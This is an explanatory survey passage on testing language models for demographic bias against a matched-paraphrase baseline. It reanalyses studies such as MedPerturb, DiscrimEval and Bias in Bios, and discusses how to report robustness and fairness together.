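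Comparing models within one study shows how much the effect of wording depends on the model. Word-level errors lowered the scores of all eight models in Brittlebench by 6.5 to 9.4 points, so a model's size and age mattered little. Substituting synonyms in MMLU questions lowered scores by 5.7 to 10.2 points for the 20 models that got more than half of the original questions right. Losses from stray characters varied far more, from 0.8 points for GPT-5 to 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Stray characters now have little effect on the newer commercial models, but misspelled and missing words still affect them about as much as they affect the open models.

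## Testing whether a group effect exceeds ordinary sensitivity to wording

A chatbot that changes its diagnosis when a tester turns a male patient into a female one may be reacting to the change in wording rather than to gender. *Compared to What?* tested this on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender mattered to the diagnosis. Changing the patient from male to female led a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters to change 14.9 percent of its answers, or about 137. Rewording one sentence of each question without changing the gender led it to change 14.1 percent, or about 130. Chance could easily produce a gap this small.

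The paper's abstract gives only this result. A version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording, and here the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). However, testing two models gives two chances of a false positive, and the usual correction would require p to be below 0.025, so the flips alone are weak evidence. A finer measure of the same model's responses did meet that threshold (p = 0.016). Gender may therefore have a small effect on the larger model's answers, but trivial rewording accounts for most of the flips that a simple count would attribute to bias.

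### A change of group is also a change of words

Changing a patient's gender in a message also changes the text. A tester can turn "28F" into "28M", replace "woman" with "man", swap every pronoun, or give the patient another name. All of these convey the same fact, but they alter different tokens in different places, and a model may react to the tokens as well as to the fact.

Suppose a trial tests whether exercise lowers blood pressure, and some patients swim while others lift weights. "The effect of exercise" has a single value only if every form of exercise works equally well. Researchers who study cause and effect call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. A test that swaps gender similarly assumes that every way of writing a gender has the same effect on the answer. This is doubtful because language models are sensitive to wording, so the raw flip rate combines the effect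 of the group with the effect of the edit.

One remedy is to repeat the test with many ways of expressing the group and see whether the effect persists. *Compared to What?* instead uses a harmless paraphrase as a baseline, like the placebo in a drug trial. The paraphrase can change the answers too, so the group edit has to change them by more.

### The test step by step

1. Choose base messages whose correct answer does not depend on the group.
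2. Make the group edit. Count the tokens that it inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the base message.
3. Have a language model paraphrase the base message while changing the same share of tokens.
4. Send all three versions to the model under test and record the probability of each possible answer.
5. Measure how far the probabilities move from the base message to the group edit, and from the base message to the paraphrase.
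6. For each message, subtract the second distance from the first, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

The last step is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, as in a comparison between variants and repeats. For the flip rate, the researchers used a bootstrap that kept the three versions of each message together.

GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases. After each attempt, the researchers told it what share of the tokens it had changed, and it had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. One base message was a 58-token Reddit question from a 28-year-old woman whose arms ached after she sneezed. Swapping her gender changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache was.

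Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits change more answers. Harmless paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens flipped 6 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home, while those that changed 60 percent flipped 14 percent. A biased model might look fair if a tester compared a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the message.

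Two edits of the same size can differ in importance. "F" states a fact about the patient, while "somewhat" adds little to its sentence. In the earlier experiments with typing errors, swapped letters did far more damage in the relevant part of a mathematics problem than in an irrelevant sentence. In the MedQA test, the paraphrase affected only one randomly chosen sentence, whereas gender words can occur throughout a question. A gender swap could therefore have a larger effect than its paraphrase simply because it changes more words, or more important ones. A closer control would change a different fact in the same place, such as the patient's age by one year.

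The researchers made that edit, but only to check that their method could detect an effect and would not report one that wasn't there. They asked the models "Is this patient male?" Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping the gender flipped 87 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 96 percent of those from the 70B model, and every measure detected the change. Because this effect is so large, detecting it is little evidence that the method would detect a moderate bias.

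### Shifts that do not flip an answer

Suppose a patient asks whether to see a doctor, and the model can answer only yes or no:

| Version of the message | Yes | No | KL divergence from the original | JS divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | – | – |
| Gender changed | 85% | 15% | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase | 93% | 7% | 0.005 | 0.001 |

"Yes" is the most likely answer in every row, so a flip rate based on the most likely answer is zero for both edits. But changing the gender tripled the chance of "no", so in normal use 10 more patients in every hundred would get that answer. The flip rate doesn't detect a shift in probability unless the most likely answer changes, which with two answers means crossing 50 percent.

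The two divergences register such shifts. If *P(k)* is the probability of answer *k* to the original and *Q(k)* its probability after the edit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

*KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂ (P(k) / Q(k))*.

For the gender edit, the KL divergence is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15) = 0.152 − 0.079 = 0.073. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.101, because the measure depends on their order. It also has no upper limit, so a single message can dominate the average if the edit makes a fairly likely answer almost impossible.

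The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average *M*:

*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)*.

In the example, *M* is 90 percent yes and 10 percent no. The two terms are 0.024 and 0.018, and their average, the divergence, is 0.021. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence always lies between 0 and 1. For this message, the paired test uses the difference 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.020.

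In the researchers' simulations, the divergences detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. The simulated effects pushed answers up or down at random, which suits a divergence because it ignores direction. However, a tester who suspects a bias against one group also needs to know which way the answers moved.

### MedPerturb, analysed twice

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, concluded that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They took 100 descriptions of patients, half of them summaries of cancer cases and half questions from Reddit, and made four edited versions of each:

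- Gender swapped.
- Gender removed.
- Uncertain: with added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think".
- Colourful: with added exclamations and words such as "really".

Four models and 36 medical students answered three questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other resource.

To measure stability, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the edited version. If *p(a, b)* is the share of cases with answer *a* before the edit and *b* after it, the formula is

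*MI = Σ p(a, b) log (p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))*.

It was higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison, which suggests, according to the paper, that the students' decisions were more stable.

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one answer dominates. Suppose a model answers "no" in all 100 cases, both before and after the edit. It has changed no answers, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. Now suppose a group of clinicians answers "yes" in 50 of the cases and "no" in the other 50, and the edit flips ten answers in each direction. They have changed 20 answers, yet their mutual information is higher, at 0.28 bits. The models in MedPerturb were close to the first example, since they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources.

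Other details of the study also make the conclusion doubtful. The students agreed with each other somewhat less than the models did, and no student read two versions of the same case. Their apparent stability therefore comes from comparing different people, who often disagreed about identical text. Even if models react more than people do to a gender swap, they may react as much to any other edit, and a comparison with human readers cannot test this.

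*Compared to What?* repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and added matched paraphrases. It used five measures: mutual information, the flip rate, the two divergences, and the correlation between answers before and after the edit. Of the 120 tests (four edits, three questions, two models and five measures), only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned the colourful edit on the 8B model, and the gender edits had no significant effect on any measure. For the question about managing at home, the colourful edit flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than its matched paraphrase did.

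"Five of 120" makes effects look rarer than they were, because it counts the same responses once for each of the five measures. There were 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and two of them showed an effect.

The researchers also tested whether each edit had a larger effect than sampling noise, the ordinary control in a test of wording. They collected ten answers to every version and compared how often each answer appeared. There are six comparisons for each edit, from three questions and two models:

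| Edit | Effect larger than repeating the same message | Effect larger than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

A tester using only the repeats would have reported 14 effects, including two of gender. The drop from 14 to 2 is not due to the paraphrases alone, because the second column also uses a different, stricter statistical test. The paper notes this but does not try to separate the causes.

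A model whose answers vary less by chance is also more likely to fail the check against repeats. On the question about managing at home, the gender swap changed both models' answers by almost exactly the same amount, but the effect was significant only for the 70B model, whose answers varied by chance less than half as much as the other model's.

The paraphrases often matched the two style edits poorly. These edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, and one colourful version of the sneezing question was so long that GPT-5.2 could not write a matching paraphrase in 50 attempts. When GPT-5.2 missed the target, the researchers used a smaller paraphrase, which makes an effect of style slightly easier to find. For the gender edits, 98 percent of the paraphrases matched.

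The results for style should also be interpreted differently from those for gender. The uncertain edit can change how sure patients are of their symptoms, so a model may be right to respond to it. The colourful edit affected the 70B model no more than a paraphrase that rewrote a similar share of the message, but patients who write that way may still get different advice. The comparison with repeats is enough to show that a model lacks robustness. A tester needs the paraphrase baseline only to claim that one particular factor caused the change.

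### Recovering the direction of an effect

The strongest raw group effects in *Compared to What?* come from DiscrimEval. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built this test for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). Each of its 70 scenarios involves a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. Filling in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five ethnic groups gives 9,450 messages.

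A group's score is its members' log-odds of a "yes" minus those of the reference person, a 60-year-old white man. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so if the reference person has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means the group's members have about a 73 percent chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the reference person, and was less favourable to people over 60.

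Because wording might matter, Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in six ways, including an emotional version, a sloppy one with typing errors, and a formal list of facts. Emotional wording increased the differences between groups and the formal list reduced them, but the direction of the differences stayed the same. This shows that the bias persists when the wording changes. It doesn't show whether changing the group affects a decision more than rewording the scenario does, which is the question the paraphrase baseline answers.

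*Compared to What?* tested the two Llama models on the scenarios, with a matched paraphrase for each edit. The raw effects resembled those for Claude. On the 70B model, the average shift was +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100. Yet none of the 14 groups had an effect significantly different from that of the paraphrases on any of the five measures.

That result is weaker evidence against bias than it appears, because none of the five measures shows which group gained. Suppose that the log-odds of a "yes" start at 0 in four scenarios. Changing the ethnic group moves them by +1, +1, +1 and +1, and paraphrasing moves them by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The movements are equally large, so the divergences are identical and the test finds no difference, even though the average shift is +1 for the group change and 0 for the paraphrases. On the 70B model, all four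 non-white groups had average shifts between +0.69 and +1.00, which looks more like the first pattern. To settle the matter, the researchers would have had to compare the average signed shifts of the groups with those of the paraphrases, which the paper does not report.

A regression can recover the direction. The researchers used it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They chose 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so gender gave no clue to the right answer. Two Qwen3 models had to say which profession each person had. The output *y* was the log-odds of "professor". The researchers swapped the gender in each biography and fitted

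*yᵢ(swapped) − yᵢ(paraphrase) = β dᵢ + εᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and *εᵢ* is whatever the gender does not explain. With this coding, *β* is simply the average of each difference multiplied by its *dᵢ*. Suppose two biographies that became female have differences of −0.7 and −0.4, and two that became male have +0.6 and +0.3. The products are −0.7, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.3, so *β* is −0.5. If the differences had nothing to do with gender, the products would tend to cancel out.

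The actual value was about −0.5 for both models, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p far below 10⁻²⁰). A shift of that size multiplies the odds of "professor" by 0.61, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent.

The models' log-odds typically lay 15 or 20 units from the average, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. On the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer for only about 0.7 percentage points more biographies than the paraphrase did, or roughly 30. So the bias is real but had little effect on this task. It might matter more when the evidence is closely balanced, as with a short biography that mentions both patients and students.

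Swapping in both directions also removes any general effect of paraphrasing from *β*. If paraphrases made the models slightly more likely to answer "professor", for example, this would affect biographies that became male and biographies that became female equally. Swapping in only one direction leaves such an effect in, which complicates the results for Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, in which a model decides whether to give treatment.

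An earlier study found that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, denied treatment more often to some groups, especially Asian men. *Compared to What?* repeated that analysis and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of those five, a matched paraphrase also changed the probability of denial significantly. This casts doubt on the original result but does not refute it, because both effects can be significant even when one is much larger.

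The researchers therefore also ran the regression with swaps that always changed a white patient into a Black or Asian one. They found no significant disadvantage relative to the paraphrases, but they tested only for a disadvantage. For Black patients, GPT-2's coefficient was +0.117 with a p-value of 0.999, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant. Either the model favoured Black patients, or the paraphrases made it less likely to recommend treatment. The second explanation is more likely, because the coefficient fell to +0.034 when the baseline was an irrelevant sentence added before the text instead of a paraphrase. Swapping some patients in the other direction would have removed the ambiguity.

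### Repeat runs and same-group names as baselines

Companies use language models to grade call-centre agents' work. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models for bias in this task. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed the agent's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, the agent's speaking style, or background information such as earlier performance scores.

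The edits changed more verdicts than the baseline did. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the most consistent model, the edits changed 5.4 percent of verdicts on average, compared with 1.3 percent for the baseline. Edits to gender alone changed 3.4 percent. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the edits and that the effects violate fairness.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow, because their baseline, a repeat of the unchanged transcript, measures only sampling noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, for example, never changed on repeats, so any edit that flipped a single verdict, even the correction of a typing error, would have exceeded its baseline.

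The study has no matched paraphrases, but its style edits give a rough idea of what they might have shown. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed across the 18 models:

| Change to the transcript | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 3.8% |
| Agent's name suggests another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Agent's name suggests another religion | 6.3% |
| Agent's name and pronouns suggest another gender | 6.8% |
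| Agent is more or less polite | 6.9% |
| Agent is more or less formal | 7.1% |
| Agent is more or less direct | 7.6% |
| Name plus religious phrases | 9.2% |
| Name plus cultural or linguistic cues | 9.7% |

Changing names and gender had no larger effect than changing politeness or formality. This comparison is rough because the style edits probably altered more words, and a politer agent may deserve a better verdict on some questions. The last two rows, where the researchers added phrases such as "Inshallah" or a few words of Spanish, are better candidates for a real group effect. But these edits also made the transcripts longer, so a fair comparison would need equally long insertions that don't suggest any group, such as "let me see".

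Names allow a simpler control than a paraphrase. A tester can replace Emily with Claire, which changes the name but not the apparent group, and compare the result with replacing Emily with Lakisha. Three years before *Compared to What?*, *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) used this idea with 1,002 passages from fiction. Each passage had two men, two women and a pronoun, and models had to identify whom the pronoun referred to. In a passage about Tom, Herbert, Julia and Maria, the control version swapped Tom with Herbert and Julia with Maria. Two further versions swapped the men with the women and changed words such as "he" and "lady" to match.

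The researchers counted how often a model was right on one version of a passage and wrong on another. They measured bias as the inconsistency between versions with different genders minus the inconsistency between versions with the same genders. This difference was positive and statistically significant for all four models, which were variants of BERT, an early language model.

This measure can reveal effects that average accuracy hides, because gains and losses cancel out in the average. BERT-large had almost equal accuracy on male and female pronouns (72.6 and 72.1 percent), but it was significantly more inconsistent across genders than within them.

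Swapping a name for another from the same group changes the same kind of word in the same place as a swap between groups, so it is a closer control than a paraphrase that edits some other part of the message. The match in Counter-GAP is imperfect because the gender versions also changed pronouns and other gendered words, while the control changed only names. Some of the extra inconsistency may come from those edits. Names can also differ in how common they are and how many tokens they use, so testers should choose names that are similar in both respects.

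### How much a null result proves

Paraphrases that change the meaning make the test too strict. *Compared to What?* acknowledges that even a small rewording of a patient description can shift the emphasis or suggest another diagnosis. Suppose paraphrases flip 14 percent of answers, but 5 of those 14 points come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, so the model was right to change its answer. The true baseline is then 9 percent, and a gender effect of 14 percent would be well above it. Paraphrases therefore need the same checks of meaning here as in a robustness test, and if a paraphrase fails, testers should discard the message from both sides of the comparison.

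Small samples also make real effects hard to detect. Suppose a gender swap flips 15 percent of answers and a paraphrase flips 10 percent, independently. With 100 messages, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points. At the corrected threshold in the MedPerturb reanalysis, the observed difference would have to exceed 12 points to be significant, so the test would miss a true difference of 5 points more than nine times in ten. The divergences detect differences better than the flip rate does, but 100 messages is still a small sample.

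A fragile model is particularly hard to convict. These are the approximate numbers of messages needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, without any correction for multiple tests:

| Answers flipped by paraphrase | Answers flipped by group edit | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 210 |
| 10% | 15% | 540 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,080 |

A group effect of a given size is harder to detect in a model that reacts more to harmless rewording. A developer could therefore pass the test by making the model less stable, which is one reason to report the paraphrase rate next to the group effect.

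Calculating the divergences requires probabilities that many commercial chatbots do not provide. Even when they are available, the probability of the next token tells testers little about the substance of a paragraph of advice. Testers can instead send each version of a message many times, sort the answers by substance and use the share of each kind in place of its probability. The repeats on MedPerturb used this method, with ten answers to each version. For 200 messages in three versions, that comes to 6,000 answers. Two small samples of answers will differ somewhat even if the message is the same, but this affects the group edit and the paraphrase alike, so it tends to cancel out when the tester subtracts one distance from the other. It still makes the comparison noisier, so detecting small shifts will take more answers or more messages.

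A test that finds no significant effect does not show that the effect is zero. For the 8B model on MedQA, the gender swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for this gap runs from about −1.8 to +3.4 points. At the upper end, the gender swap would have flipped about 31 more of the 919 answers than the paraphrase did. To claim that a model has no important group effect, a tester should first decide how large a gap would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below it. The MedQA result would support that claim if the limit were 5 points, but not if it were 2.

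Even if the gap were zero, the changed answers could still put one group at a disadvantage. MedQA has an answer key, so testers can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on the male and female versions of the same questions.

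## Reporting robustness and fairness together

A chatbot can pass a robustness test and fail a fairness test, or the reverse, because the two tests compare different pairs of messages. Suppose Emily and Lakisha each ask the rice question in neutral and in casual English, and the right answer is four days. Four imaginary chatbots might answer like this:

| Chatbot | Emily, neutral | Emily, casual | Lakisha, neutral | Lakisha, casual |
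|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and fair | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Robust but unfair | 4 days | 4 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fair but not robust | 4 days | 10 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| Neither | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | 10 days |

The robust but unfair chatbot passes any test that varies only the wording, and the fair but fragile one passes any test that varies only the name. The chatbot in the last row can pass both kinds of test. If the tester varies the style only in Emily's messages and varies the name only in neutral English, the answers match in every comparison, even though Lakisha gets dangerous advice whenever she writes casually.

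### A single criterion for both

Li and colleagues, whose entailment check screens out rewordings that change the meaning, describe the same four combinations and propose one condition that only a robust and fair system meets. Let *v* be a text whose correct label is *y*. Let *v′* be any copy of *v* that differs only in its group markers, with *v* itself counting as one of the copies, and let *δ* be any meaning-preserving rewording. The condition is

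*D(y, f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ ε* for every *v′* and every *δ*,

where *f* is the model, ⊕ means "with this rewording applied", *D* measures the error and *ε* is the tolerance. The model therefore has to be right for every group in every wording. A chatbot that tells everybody "three weeks" fails.

A model that meets the joint condition also passes both separate tests. Robustness follows at once, because *v* is one of the copies. For fairness, the proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

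*D(f(v ⊕ δ), f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ D(f(v ⊕ δ), y) + D(y, f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ 2ε*.

The factor of two appears because the two answers can be wrong in opposite directions. If the right answer is four days and the tolerance is one day, Emily may hear three days and Lakisha five, a difference of two days. The limit is tighter for accuracy because two error rates between 0 and 10 percent can differ by at most 10 points.

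Passing separate robustness and fairness tests guarantees less. Suppose the model's output for *v* is within *ε* of the truth and, as Dwork and colleagues' condition requires, its outputs for *v* and *v′* differ by at most *K* times the distance *d* between the two texts. The error for *v′* can then be as large as *ε + K × d*. For example, if Emily's answer can be off by one day and Lakisha's can differ from Emily's by one day, Lakisha's can be off by two days. Even this weaker guarantee requires the fairness condition to hold for the reworded texts, so testing fairness on neutral messages doesn't establish it for casual ones.

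The theorem's proof does not cover cross-entropy, a common training loss that Li and colleagues give as an example of *D*, because cross-entropy does not obey the triangle inequality.

They tested four language models of the BERT type on biographies, online comments, film reviews and census records turned into sentences. Programs searched for harmful synonyms, and the scores show how often each model withstood the search:

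| Model | Joint criterion | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 60.5% (1st) | 70.4% (3rd) | 97.2% (4th) |
| BERT | 59.2% (2nd) | 71.3% (2nd) | 97.7% (1st) |
| RoBERTa | 58.0% (3rd) | 70.0% (4th) | 97.5% (2nd) |
| DistilBERT | 57.4% (4th) | 71.7% (1st) | 97.2% (3rd) |

DistilBERT ranks first on robustness and last on the joint criterion. But the fairness scores span only half a percentage point and the robustness scores only 1.7 points. The paper gives no margins of error, so another run might produce a different order. Each column also comes from a different search program.

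Searches for particular kinds of failure give clearer evidence. When the program searched for cases where the models got the original text right but its counterpart wrong, their average score was 93 percent on robustness and 82 percent on fairness. When it searched for cases where they got both texts wrong in the same way, they averaged 71 percent on robustness and 94 percent on fairness. The joint score was low in both searches, at 75 and 69 percent.

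The "robust but biased" failures count as robust only because the model has to stay correct on just the original text. A robustness test that included the counterpart would catch them. They may also have little to do with bias. The program could change "talk" to "discuss" in the man's biography and to "chat" in the woman's, so the different synonyms might explain the different outcomes. When both texts had to use the same synonyms, these failures fell from 18.0 to 7.9 percent of pairs. Separating the effect of gender from ordinary sensitivity to wording in the remaining cases would still require a paraphrase baseline.

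All four models are classifiers that choose from fixed labels. For a chatbot, a list of required points has to replace the label *y*, and the tester has to estimate the error from repeated runs. The tester can only try a sample of wordings, so the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. For questions with no right answer, the tester can still compare the answers with each other, but the theorem no longer applies.

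### Crossing groups with styles

In a crossed design, the tester sends every question in every combination of group and style. Suppose the accuracy comes out like this:

| | Neutral style | Casual style | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Group B | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

A fairness test on the neutral prompts shows no gap between the groups, but the crossed test shows a gap of 10 points in casual style. A robustness test that pooled the groups would show a loss of 15 points, which is wrong for both groups.

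The tester needs to vary the group marker and the style independently. A stored user name works well because the tester can send the same casual message for both groups. Dialect does not work well because it is both a style and a group marker.

Crossed tests also need more data than simple ones. With 400 questions in each cell and independent results, the 10-point casual gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. The difference between the two losses, which statisticians call the interaction, has a margin of about 7 points because it combines the errors of four cells. With 100 questions per cell, the margins double, and the tester could easily miss both effects. Using the same questions in all four cells usually narrows the margins.

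Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues came close to this design in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They altered patients' messages in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces and a more colourful tone, and compared the advice that four models gave to male and female patients. They also sent the unaltered messages repeatedly to allow for sampling noise. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Men's advice on whether to manage at home changed more often after some edits, but the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often than men, so a flip rate alone would have misleadingly suggested that men were worse affected.

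The men and women in these data were different patients with different complaints, so differences between their cases may explain part of the gap. A fully crossed design would present each case with both genders in every format. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old.

Flip rates are also easy to mistake for a shift in one direction. MIT News reported that the altered messages led to 7 to 9 percent more suggestions to manage at home. In the paper, that range describes changes in either direction, and the shift towards managing at home was about 5 percent.

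Testers can also cross two styles. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, combined typing errors with grammar that imitates learners of English. They calculated

*δ = (loss from grammar + loss from typing errors) − loss from both together*,

which is zero if the losses simply add up. On school mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8 percent in clean English, 91.0 percent with heavy typing errors, 71.7 percent with grammar modelled on Arabic speakers' English, and 64.6 percent with both. The separate losses are 5.8 and 25.1 points and the combined loss is 32.2, so *δ* is −1.3 points.

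Across all models and versions of the mathematics test, *δ* averaged almost exactly zero, so the separate tests predicted the effect of the combination well on average. They did not predict it well elsewhere; on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for example, Llama 3 8B's combined loss was 11 points smaller than the separate losses implied.

These results are weak evidence about real learners. A program wrote the errors, and people who checked a sample found that only 60 to 73 percent of the grammar rewrites kept both the meaning and the key information. Some of the 25 points must therefore come from problems that were missing information the model needed.

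*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a larger crossed test: 120,640 generated pairs of prompts that name different social groups. The pairs cover 1,438 topics and include questions, recommendations, directions and clarifications, worded in varied ways. A tester could check whether a group effect on one topic persists when the phrasing changes. But many pairs ask about the groups themselves, as in "how does ease of employment affect men?", and an accurate answer about women may differ. The paper also describes swapping the group as a test of both robustness and fairness, so readers of a "robustness" score based on this collection should check what the tester changed.

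### When equal treatment gives unequal service

A chatbot can serve one group worse even if every cell of the crossed table is equal for both groups. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent in neutral style and 75 percent in casual style for everyone, but people in group A write casually 20 percent of the time and people in group B 60 percent of the time. The expected accuracy is

- group A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87 percent
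- group B: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81 percent

Swapping the names in a message would reveal no difference, because the chatbot gives the same answer to the same message whoever sends it. But group B still gets six fewer correct answers per hundred questions. This gap equals the loss from casual style multiplied by the difference in how often the groups use it (15 × 0.4 = 6 points). A developer who cut the loss from 15 to 5 points would cut the gap to 2 without knowing anything about the users' groups.

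Whether it is unfair for a chatbot to answer casually written messages differently depends partly on how fairness is defined. It is a robustness problem under a definition based on treatment, and also a fairness problem under one based on outcomes. The fix is the same in both cases, but only the definition based on outcomes gives evaluators a reason to measure who writes casually.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, relate robustness and fairness by treating fairness as a form of stability. Individual fairness is stability when one person's data change slightly, which is close to wording robustness. Group fairness is stability when the mix of groups changes. If a classifier approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, its overall approval rate is *0.8 − 0.4π*, where *π* is the second group's share of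 the population. As *π* goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, a drop equal to the gap between the groups.

The chatbot example has the same form. If *s* is the share of casual messages, accuracy is *90 − 15s* percent, and the robustness loss is the size of the slope, 15 percentage points.

Both problems can occur together. Suppose the chatbot has the accuracies from the crossed table, and group A writes casually 20 percent of the time and group B 60 percent. Group A then averages 88 percent accuracy and group B 78. If group B got group A's accuracy in each style, it would average 84, so 4 of the 10 points come from writing casually more often and 6 from worse treatment. If group A instead got group B's accuracy in each style, it would average 86, which attributes 8 points to writing casually more often and 2 to worse treatment. Both calculations are valid, so a tester who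 publishes such a split has to say which one they used.

It is hard to get reliable figures for how often each group uses a style, and people may change how they write once they learn what the chatbot handles well. A tester can still publish the gap between groups for several plausible rates of use.

### Two scores, a pass mark, the worst cell or an index

Four more imaginary chatbots show how much the reporting method matters. The loss is the drop in average accuracy from neutral to casual style, and the gap is the difference in average accuracy between the groups, weighting each style equally.

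| Chatbot | A, neutral | A, casual | B, neutral | B, casual | Loss | Gap | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 15 | 5 | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| 4 | 95% | 93% | 85% | 83% | 2 | 10 | 83% |

A developer can tell from two separate scores what kind of repair is needed. But chatbot 1's average gap of 5 points does not show that the gap is 10 points in casual style and zero in neutral style.

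*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a medical study with separate scores, tested five models and ten physicians on judging whether patients needed care. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the original cases, 91.7 percent, but lost 10.1 points when patients wrote in a colourful tone. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy but lost at most 3.6 points from any change of gender or tone. On cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all the edits, and MedGemma lost 1.3.

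The researchers edited tone in only two of their four datasets, so a comparison of tone with gender may partly be a comparison of datasets. They also did not combine tone edits with gender edits, so they could not detect a gender gap that appears only in one tone.

Separate scores also have to measure what their names suggest. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) reports one score for variation within a group and another for differences between groups. The paper describes the within-group score as sensitivity to that group's phrasings, but the formula measures sampling noise, which is the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the exact prompt is known.

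**A pass mark on each score** stops a good result on one from making up for a bad result on the other. If the limits are a 10-point loss and a 5-point gap, only chatbot 3 passes. Yet group B gets better answers from chatbot 4, which fails on fairness, than from chatbot 3. A pass mark on differences also needs a minimum accuracy, or a developer could pass by making the service worse for everyone. Another problem is that a small difference in score can change the result. Chatbot 1 is exactly at the fairness limit, so in a real test chance would decide which side of the limit it fell on.

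**Accuracy for the worst group under the worst wording** ranks chatbot 4 first, at 83 percent. No group's accuracy falls below this score under any wording tested, and of the four scores it is the closest to the joint criterion. But it does not show that chatbot 4 gives group B ten fewer correct answers per hundred than group A. It also counts a rare combination of group and wording as much as a common one.

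As in Brittlebench, the worst of many noisy scores tends to look worse than it is. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two tests, one on medicine and one on personal finance. Each had 72 cells, one for each combination of 24 ways of asking and three measures of quality. The paper reported the average of all cells, the average of the worst quarter and the single worst cell. For Llama 4 Scout on finance, these were 2.42, 2.79 and 3.13, where lower is better. The average of the worst quarter is a sensible compromise, because one unlucky cell affects it less than the single worst score.

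Xu and colleagues use the term fairness only for phrasings that suggest low health or financial literacy, because users with low literacy are least able to notice what is missing from an answer. They treat language and register as robustness issues. Signs of low literacy made answers less complete in both health and finance, while colloquial wording had no clear effect in the medical test. A single "casual user" style that combined colloquial wording with signs of low literacy would have hidden this difference.

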